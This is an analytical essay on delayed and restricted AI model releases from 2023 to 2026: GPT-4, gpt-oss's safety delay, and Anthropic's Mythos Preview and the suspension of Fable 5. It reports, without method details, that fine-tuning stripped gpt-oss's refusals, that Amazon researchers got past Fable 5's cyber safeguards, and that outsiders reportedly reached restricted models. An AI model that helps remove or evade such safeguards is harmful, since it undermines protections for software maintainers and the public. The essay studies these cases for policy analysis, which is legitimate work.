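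OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered by Business Today (2023). Microsoft then spent several months repairing the chatbot. The warning counts in OpenAI's favour, but it also shows that a developer that shares a withheld model with a partner has limited control over it and depends on the partner being willing to wait. Microsoft had a small share of the search market and much to gain from moving before Google.

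### GPT-4's lead over its rivals

No competitor released a model as good as GPT-4 while OpenAI was holding it back. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% at launch, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the highest-scoring model from outside OpenAI, a Google model trained for the test. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, GPT-4 solved 67.0% and GPT-3.5 48.1%. OpenAI chose the tests and ran them on its own model, but rivals' later results also showed a large lead.

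GPT-4's lead lasted about a year. Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, was weaker. Google's Gemini Ultra opened to subscribers in February 2024, and Claude 3 Opus followed in March with a reported 86.8% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-4's original score. OpenAI had improved GPT-4 in the meantime, so comparisons with the 2023 version slightly overstate how far rivals had caught up.

For about 19 months from August 2022, OpenAI had a model that no rival could match, but it did not sell the model for the first seven months, more than a third of that time. The loss was smaller in practice because part of those seven months went into necessary work. An earlier release might also have led rivals to release their models sooner, in which case the year OpenAI spent selling the leading model would have started earlier but lasted no longer.

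The forecasters' extra six months also look less damaging to OpenAI in hindsight. Had OpenAI waited until September 2023, it would still have released GPT-4 before any rival had an equal model. But from July, Claude 2 would probably have been a better chatbot than ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, and Microsoft would have gone on offering GPT-4 through Bing. OpenAI also could not have known in March how long its rivals would take to match GPT-4.

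### ChatGPT's success and the missing loss

OpenAI's finances show no sign of damage from the delay. Its annualised revenue of $2 billion for 2023 covers all its products, and OpenAI has not reported GPT-4's share. The model helped to sell ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription whose members got GPT-4 on the day of its release.

Lost subscriptions were probably a small part of the cost. If releasing GPT-4 earlier had brought in a million extra subscribers for three months, OpenAI would have gained $60 million, less than 1% of the $10 billion that Microsoft was planning to invest in January 2023. The delay could hardly have put off Microsoft, OpenAI's most important investor, since its engineers must already have been building GPT-4 into Bing and it could judge the model before the public release.

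Any larger loss from the delay is hard to see because ChatGPT was growing at record speed on an older model while OpenAI held GPT-4 back. A GPT-4 chatbot might have grown even faster and kept more of its early users. It might equally have overwhelmed OpenAI's servers, because a bigger model generally needs more computing power.

The wait also improved GPT-4. OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false, which it could not have had before December, and used them to train GPT-4 to make things up less often. OpenAI also used GPT-4 internally to write clearer content rules and label data for its moderation filters. It could wait to release GPT-4 because ChatGPT was already leading the market. Anthropic had nothing on sale in 2022, so waiting was a much bigger risk for it.

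### From months to days

OpenAI did not test GPT-4o, a faster successor that could also handle speech, for as long as it had tested GPT-4. In 2024 staff had nine days to test the new model's safety, according to sources cited by Fortune (2024). An OpenAI representative cited in the Sun Journal acknowledged that the timing was tight but said the company had prepared for it. Staff rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

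In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety tests from months to days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some researchers said the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

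OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, citing automated tests and its practice of testing nearly final models. Automation is a fair answer to part of the criticism, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. The difference in hours is also smaller than the headline suggests. An evaluator working eight hours a day for nine days would spend 72 hours on a model, more than any of the GPT-4 experts who described their work to the Financial Times.

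Over several rounds, GPT-4's testers found faults, OpenAI retrained the model, and the testers checked it again. Nine days is too short for that. A company that finds a serious fault a week before launch can add a filter, fall back on an older version or delay the release, but it can hardly retrain the model and have outside experts check the new one. Testing a nearly final model has the same weakness as ARC's tests of GPT-4, because later training can add abilities that nobody has examined.

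Competition is the most likely reason for the change. In 2022 no competitor matched OpenAI, but by 2025 several could overtake it within months. OpenAI also released models more often, and many were improved versions of ones it had already tested, which justifies shorter tests for some of them. But Kokotajlo pointed out that no US law required developers to tell the public what their models could do, so outsiders could not reliably check which releases needed longer testing.

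By 2026 OpenAI was testing its models in stages, from sealed-off research to staff use to public release. This makes a single test period harder to define, because employees are already using the model for work during part of the testing. The pressure to release had not eased. Days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an argument inside the company over how fast it could safely go. By the end of the month, OpenAI had cancelled that model's successor.

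## OpenAI's delayed open-weight model of 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to allow more time for safety testing. Three months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that the company had cut the time for its safety tests from months to days. OpenAI released the model on 5 August as gpt-oss, in two sizes that anyone could download for free. During the wait, Chinese developers released strong open models, and China passed the United States in total downloads of such models. But the safety delay lasted only about three weeks, and the download figures suggest that it contributed almost nothing to China's lead.

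### Why open weights call for more caution

A developer can withdraw a hosted model or cut off people who misuse it, but it can do neither with an open-weight model. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported a post in which Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could also retrain the model to bypass its refusals or make it better at causing harm.

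When OpenAI retrained a copy of gpt-oss to answer unsafe requests, the refusal rate fell almost to zero and the model kept its general abilities. Refusals therefore offer little protection against a skilled attacker, and the developer of an open-weight model has to assess what such a person could turn it into.

### The June and July postponements

Early in 2025, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit, in a comment quoted by Willison, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models, but that not everyone at the company agreed and changing course was not its highest priority. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model with reasoning abilities within the year, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. The company later aimed for the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until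 summer*.

On 10 June Altman moved the release to later in the summer. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025), he wrote that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed a bit longer. Taken at face value, this was an ordinary product delay, with the company waiting because it expected to have something better to release.

On 11 July, Altman postponed the launch planned for the following week, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. He gave no new date. The model came out about three weeks later than OpenAI had planned in early July, and about five weeks after the original deadline.

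The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched its open-weight model Kimi K2 in the same week as the July announcement, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted. A sceptic could suspect that OpenAI wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison, but OpenAI's published tests include comparisons with models released that month, so at least some of the safety testing continued after the postponement.

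### Testing the worst case

Standard tests put gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, below OpenAI's "High" level of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Those tests covered only the model as OpenAI would release it. To test what an attacker could turn it into, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed the model's refusals and then retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release these versions.

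The test was demanding because the imagined attacker had technical experts, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, so the attacker's budget could have been similar to the cost of the original training run.

Retraining improved the model's results on many biology tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". The retrained model also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found that the model performed about as well as o3 on average.

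The version trained for cybersecurity barely improved. Without hints, it solved none of the exercises on simulated computer networks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and more cybersecurity training did little to correct them.

As one precaution, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. The cut had less effect than expected, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model OpenAI had trained without it.

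METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data, updated one test and created another. Those changes suggest that the review influenced the plan, though OpenAI still decided which advice to follow and whether to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and the tools they gave the model were fairly simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of it. They also didn't retrain the Chinese comparison models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, but would not advance them substantially.

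### What Chinese developers released that summer

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, describe a wave of very capable open models from several Chinese organisations in the summer of 2025. Three of them served as comparisons in OpenAI's safety tests:

- DeepSeek R1-0528, a May update of the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model
- Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in the week of the July postponement
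- Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, released later in July

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with a DeepSeek model, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through its tests. No open model was consistently the best at biology. OpenAI concluded that the two newer models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of capability already available.

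Waiting had thus made the release easier to justify, because rivals had released similar capabilities in the meantime. But Wallace and colleagues warned that if every developer reasoned this way, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still take open models to a "High" level. They argued that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

On general tests, OpenAI mostly compared gpt-oss with its own hosted models. The larger version scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and came close to o4-mini overall. In two public rankings, the voting site Arena (formerly LMArena) and an index of test scores by the firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in late 2024 and still led in January 2026. So gpt-oss did not regain the lead for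 the United States, and releasing it three weeks earlier probably would not have changed that.

The models also suited different users. Gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b can run in 16 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of Moonshot's model, has about a trillion parameters. Someone who wanted a model for one machine would probably not have chosen Kimi just because gpt-oss was three weeks late.

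### Did three weeks change anything?

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They estimate that total downloads of Chinese models passed those of US models in late July 2025. By then, OpenAI would have released gpt-oss if it had kept to its plan.

| Start of month | Leader in total downloads | Size of lead |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | United States | 80 million |
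| August 2025 | China | 23 million |
| March 2026 | China | 428 million |

China gained about 21 million downloads a month on the United States between March and August 2025, and about 58 million a month over the next seven months, when gpt-oss was available. The trend began well before the delay and strengthened after the delay ended.

Early downloads of gpt-oss-120b give a rough idea of what an earlier release could have changed. People downloaded it about 788,000 times in its first 14 days and 2.7 million times in its first 30. By May 2026, the smaller version had about 1.8 times as many downloads as the larger one. If that ratio also held at the start, releasing both versions in mid-July would have added about 2.2 million downloads to the US total by the end of July, and releasing them at the end of June would have added about 7.6 million. China would have been ahead by August in either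 case.

The delay's lasting effect was probably small too. From its third month to its sixth, gpt-oss-120b gained about 124,000 downloads a day. Three extra weeks at that rate, with the same allowance for the smaller version, would have brought OpenAI about 7 million more downloads, less than 2% of China's lead in March 2026.

These calculations assume that an earlier gpt-oss would have spread at the same speed, but it might have spread faster with a few days' head start on Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because automated systems download the same model repeatedly, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of people. Lambert and Brand changed how they collected data in July and August 2025, so the exact week when China took the lead is uncertain. None of this could plausibly explain a gap of hundreds of millions of downloads.

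Usage figures also show that Chinese models were popular before the delay. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, supplied monthly figures for the ten most-used open models. DeepSeek's models accounted for up to 75.6% of the text processed in June 2025, before OpenAI missed its original deadline. By January 2026 DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, but another Chinese company, Xiaomi, had reached 27.2%.

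OpenAI's gpt-oss models were popular despite the delay. By 23 May 2026, people had downloaded the larger version 37.8 million times, more than six times as often as the next model in its size class. The smaller version, with 68.3 million downloads, also led its class. OpenAI gave the models away, so any loss from missed downloads would have been in influence among developers, not direct sales.

### The years without an open model

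OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. The 300 weeks between the two releases were about a hundred times as long as the July postponement. During that time, other companies established the models that most developers came to build on.

The French company Mistral led first, in late 2023, and Meta's Llama models led in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen models gained ground from September 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen 2.5. Qwen's share of new derivatives, which are models made by adapting an existing one, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Such popularity tends to last, because developers who have adapted a model and written software around it have a reason to choose its successor.

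Counts that also include models for images and other tasks show a similar change. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for up to 60% of Hugging Face downloads at the end of 2022, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. OpenAI contributed through models such as CLIP, which matches images with text, so it had not abandoned open releases altogether. In 2025, China had 44.2% of downloads of models up to a year old, and the United States had 27.9%. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) put China's share of downloads over the previous year at 41%.

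An open language model from OpenAI in 2023 or 2024 might have slowed this shift, but the company's absence can't explain all of it. Meta kept releasing open models, yet its share of the open-model text processed through OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, after Llama 4 was poorly received.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release an open-weight model, since a good free model could have taken customers from the ones it sold. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, observed that even with gpt-oss, the company kept its most valuable intellectual property to itself. OpenAI gave up influence over open models in the years it held back, but probably protected some of its income.

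### US and Chinese open models in late 2026

Chinese models remain ahead in use. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's summer review, reported that most US open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July were adaptations of Chinese models, including fine-tuned, compressed and converted versions. In five of those seven months, the largest original US model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one always had at least 754 billion. But a model's size is a poor guide to how much it is used, since models above 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of downloads of models whose size is known.

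The largest download claims need caution. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reported more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Qwen's figure averages about 500 million a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand counted in February, so the two counts may not cover the same models.

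US developers, including Nvidia, Meta and the start-ups Thinking Machines and Reflection, released more open models that autumn. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese report on Hugging Face's autumn review, found that Chinese models still held most of the top places for popularity. It also found that the leading open models were two to five months behind closed ones on some tests. Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini received 6,921 likes in 13 days, a record pace for a Western model, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had received more than 13,000 in its first month. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had been downloaded 2.44 million times, slightly fewer than gpt-oss-120b in its first 30 days.

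## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to sell it to the public. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic gave it first to organisations that could repair them, through Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that blocked most security work. Three days later the US government intervened, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Anthropic therefore experienced both a planned hold and a sudden, imposed one in a single quarter, with nearly the same technology.

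### From Glasswing to Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives about 50 organisations access |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The US government issues an export directive, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets about 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
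| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Anthropic moves Glasswing's members into a wider access programme |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. A blog post about the model's risks had leaked through human error before the announcement, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

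Anthropic held the model back because it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in video software, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

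The model's hacking skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains. Any rival model that was equally good at programming would therefore probably be similarly good at hacking. Anthropic could give defenders a head start but could not stop rivals from building such models.

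The hold lasted nine weeks, from the announcement to the release of Fable 5. Some partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April, so the hold lasted perhaps three months if counted from the first outside use. In another sense it never ended, because Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview itself on general sale and still gives its strongest security capabilities only to professionals who apply and qualify.

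Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with cybersecurity, separate programs called classifiers detect the request and pass it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers also covered most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic set them to be cautious, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the security safeguards for Mythos 5 and released it only to Glasswing partners.

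The timing of that release is a little awkward for Anthropic. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, dated 2 June 2026, the company wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it declared its own strong enough. The work may have been nearly finished by then, since Anthropic had moved staff to double the team responsible in the month before launch. But it had also just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and a public release of its best model would help the listing.

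### Thousands of flaws found, hundreds repaired

On 22 May Anthropic reported in a progress update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, of which 400 were serious.

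Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed in total. Some secrecy is normal, because security researchers usually wait 90 days before describing a flaw, or about 45 days after a repair, so that people can update their software. But it means outsiders can't check the figures for the largest part of the programme.

The evidence is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and keeps a public tally of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the tally for 22 May, and *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), a German analysis, gives the tally for 2 November.

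| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed rose from 6% to 12%. Maintainers fixed about three a day between the two dates. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open in November, although some of those reports are duplicates or describe flaws that are trivial or not real.

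People had become the bottleneck, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write a report and design a repair, and many maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic said some of them had asked it to slow down. In the spring it paid outside security firms to check findings before maintainers received them. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity, 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating. This checking was slow, so in October Anthropic launched a scanner that projects could sign up for. By November it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports at the projects' request.

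Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been the programme's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick traced that number to one status label in Anthropic's records that leaves out repairs maintainers published without answering the bug report. It also pointed out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. The higher figure of 629 seems fairer, though it is still under 2% of everything the model flagged.

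Other parts of the criticism are better supported. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings and was left with one low-severity flaw. The project rejected 19 of the 34 later curl reports that became public and confirmed six, all minor. Anthropic has acknowledged that some maintainers consider its severity ratings inflated.

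Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. The number does not show whether it was, because few flaws would also be exploited if defenders had repaired the important ones before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the hold.

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, most of the reported open-source flaws had not been fixed. Even the standard 90-day disclosure period, counted from 7 April, would not have ended until 6 July. In June, the main protection for that software was Fable 5's refusal to look for the flaws. The nine weeks since 7 April had done more for companies such as Mozilla that could repair their own code.

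The restriction also kept the model from many defenders. By June about 200 organisations had been offered access, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, argues that as many defenders as possible should have such tools even if some attackers get them too, much as publishing source code helps both sides but makes software safer overall. That argument is weaker where repairs take months, because an attacker with the same model needs to find only one flaw that hasn't been fixed yet.

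### Credits and lost sales

The most visible cost was the $100 million in free usage credits that Anthropic promised to partners, plus $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. After using their credits, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. At those prices, $100 million buys 4 trillion tokens of input or 800 billion of output.

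The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it paid only for the computing, not the list price. Two months later, Fable 5 went on sale at $10 and $50, and at those prices the same number of tokens would have cost a customer $40 million. The $100 million was also the most that partners could use, and even that was less than 1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion.

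Lost sales could easily have exceeded the value of the credits. The 63 days between the announcement and Fable 5's release all fell in the second quarter, and at that quarter's average rate, Anthropic took in about $8 billion over the period. If putting Mythos Preview on general sale had raised that revenue by 1.25%, the lost sales would have equaled the value of all the credits. A 10% increase would have been worth about $800 million.

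A rise of 10% is conceivable but probably too high. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as its successor, which would have put off many buyers, and some of those who paid would have bought less of Claude Opus. Several of the companies most able to afford it were already members of Glasswing. On the other hand, one quarter's revenue doesn't include what new customers gained in April would have spent later.

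Anthropic's accounts show no obvious damage from the hold. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, according to Sacra, and rose 144% in the second, when the hold took place. That was about 6% more than the $10.9 billion the company had expected, a forecast reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI for the first time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion.

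Such growth can still hide a loss, but the third quarter provides a rough check because Fable 5 was on general sale throughout. If keeping this class of model from the public had severely reduced revenue, sales should have jumped. Instead they rose by $5.4 billion, less than the $6.8 billion of the quarter before. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that price cuts and discounts had taken about $600 million off the increase, which explains only part of the difference. Too much else changed between the two quarters for the comparison to be conclusive, but it makes a loss of several billion dollars look unlikely.

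The hold did not slow Anthropic's technical work either. The company had a successor ready in nine weeks and did not start a training run late, although it would do so in November.

### Publicity or a shortage of computers

Garrity wrote that he had wondered at the launch whether Glasswing was "an overhyped marketing campaign", a suspicion researchers had also voiced about GPT-2 in 2019. There are grounds for this suspicion, since Anthropic announced thousands of flaws but gave details of very few, and the story of a model too dangerous to sell made headlines just before the company prepared to offer shares. Fortune (2026) reported that by June investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion.

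Unlike in 2019, independent testers had access to the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. Mozilla's repairs are also public and would have been hard to fake. The ability Anthropic cited as its reason for waiting was real, although the company surely welcomed the attention and may have exaggerated how serious the average flaw was.

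The other suspicion is that Anthropic had too few computers to serve Mythos Preview to everyone and claimed to be restricting access on principle. The evidence is indirect. The model's high price suggests that it was expensive to run. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, then require subscribers to buy credits until there was enough capacity. In the third quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on computing power bought at short notice.

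A computer shortage can't explain what Anthropic did in June, however. It sold Fable 5 to anybody but restricted Mythos 5, although the two models need the same computers and cost the same. They differed in their security safeguards. In April, a shortage may well have been a second reason for waiting. If so, the hold cost Anthropic less than the estimates above, because it could not have served many more customers anyway.

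### How soon rivals caught up

OpenAI had a model of similar skill within weeks. AISI tests models on 95 security tasks at four difficulty levels, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the expert-level results.

| Model | Developer | Expert tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
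| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

A real attack requires many steps in sequence, so AISI also tests models in simulated networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours, The Decoder reported. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and was the second model to do so, after Mythos Preview.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better. AISI reported that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5, and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better at The Last Ones, because a gap that large would appear more than a third of the time even if the models were equally good. Completing the second simulation is better evidence that Anthropic kept some lead.

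Anthropic was citing these newer results by 22 May, so OpenAI had come close within about six weeks of Glasswing's launch. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, but sold ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public.

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. GPT-5.5 does not prove the forecast wrong, because it comes from only one competitor. But the forecast is a poor guide to how much time the hold gave defenders, because a single public model is enough to help attackers if they can get around its safeguards. Up to the first rival model, the defenders' lead was about six weeks, plus whatever time they had before the announcement.

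Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. Counting from April, a Chinese equivalent to Mythos Preview would have appeared between July and December 2026. In June the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored 62.1 on a test of repairing real software, ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6, according to corsummit.netlify.app (2026). If hacking ability comes with coding ability, as it did at Anthropic, GLM-5.2 may also be better at hacking than earlier Chinese models. But the test did not measure hacking ability, and GPT-5.5's coding score was well below Fable 5's.

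None of this suggests that the hold helped OpenAI catch up. GPT-5.5 arrived too soon for OpenAI to have started it in response to Glasswing. OpenAI gained the chance to sell the strongest model on the market until 9 June, but Anthropic's revenue still grew much faster than OpenAI's in that quarter.

### The directive of 12 June

Two days after Fable 5 went on sale, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about it. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get security help from the model that its safeguards should have blocked. At least five other companies also contacted the government, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

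On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By Anthropic's account, a call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. it received a written directive, issued under export control rules, that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) pointed out that this included its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

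Anthropic insisted that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws in later tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what an ordinary defender would ask.

A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated and that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the fault or paused access itself. Officials may also have had reasons they did not give at the time. *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Tauschek and Wong, 2026) relayed an Associated Press report that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a joint exercise. Ferren adds that unauthorised people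 had reportedly got into restricted models, which would mean that the restrictions had partly failed.

Both sides made concessions. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and quick reports of any serious failure in its safeguards. The government allowed a group of US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted all restrictions four days later.

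### What customers and rivals did in the meantime

Software that called Fable 5 stopped working. The devtake.pages.dev article *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* advised developers to switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, which the directive did not affect, and to keep another company's model ready as a backup. No published figures show how many switched to a rival's model. Most developers had used Fable 5 for three days at most, so going back to Opus 4.8 would have been easy.

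The suspension gave OpenAI an opportunity because it left GPT-5.5 as the best model that people could use, as The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* observed. Developers of open-weight models could also gain, because no government order can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. But not all of their new releases were responses to the suspension. The Canadian company Cohere released its North Mini Code on the day Fable 5 launched, according to kapook.pages.dev, three days before the suspension.

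OpenAI could not use a new model to extend its advantage. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 organisations, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The public got access around 9 July, as Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported, about a week after Fable 5 returned.

The direct loss to Anthropic was therefore probably small. At the quarter's average rate, the company would have taken in about $2.3 billion during the suspension, which lasted about 18 days. If Fable 5 would have supplied a tenth of that, and half of its buyers used older Claude models instead, Anthropic would have lost about $115 million. Subscribers were due to have Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so for more than half of the suspension the lost sales came mainly from businesses that paid by use.

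The government's order does not seem to have worried investors much. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central estimate of a listing late in the year at about $1.1 trillion, though it raised the odds of a much worse result until the government lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

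### Why a sudden withdrawal is different

Nobody outside Glasswing had built anything on Mythos Preview in April, so withholding it didn't break anyone's product. Withdrawing a model after release does break products, and it makes customers wonder whether the next model will be withdrawn too. That doubt can outlast the suspension and spread to models the order didn't cover. It also extends to American suppliers in general. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on US models.

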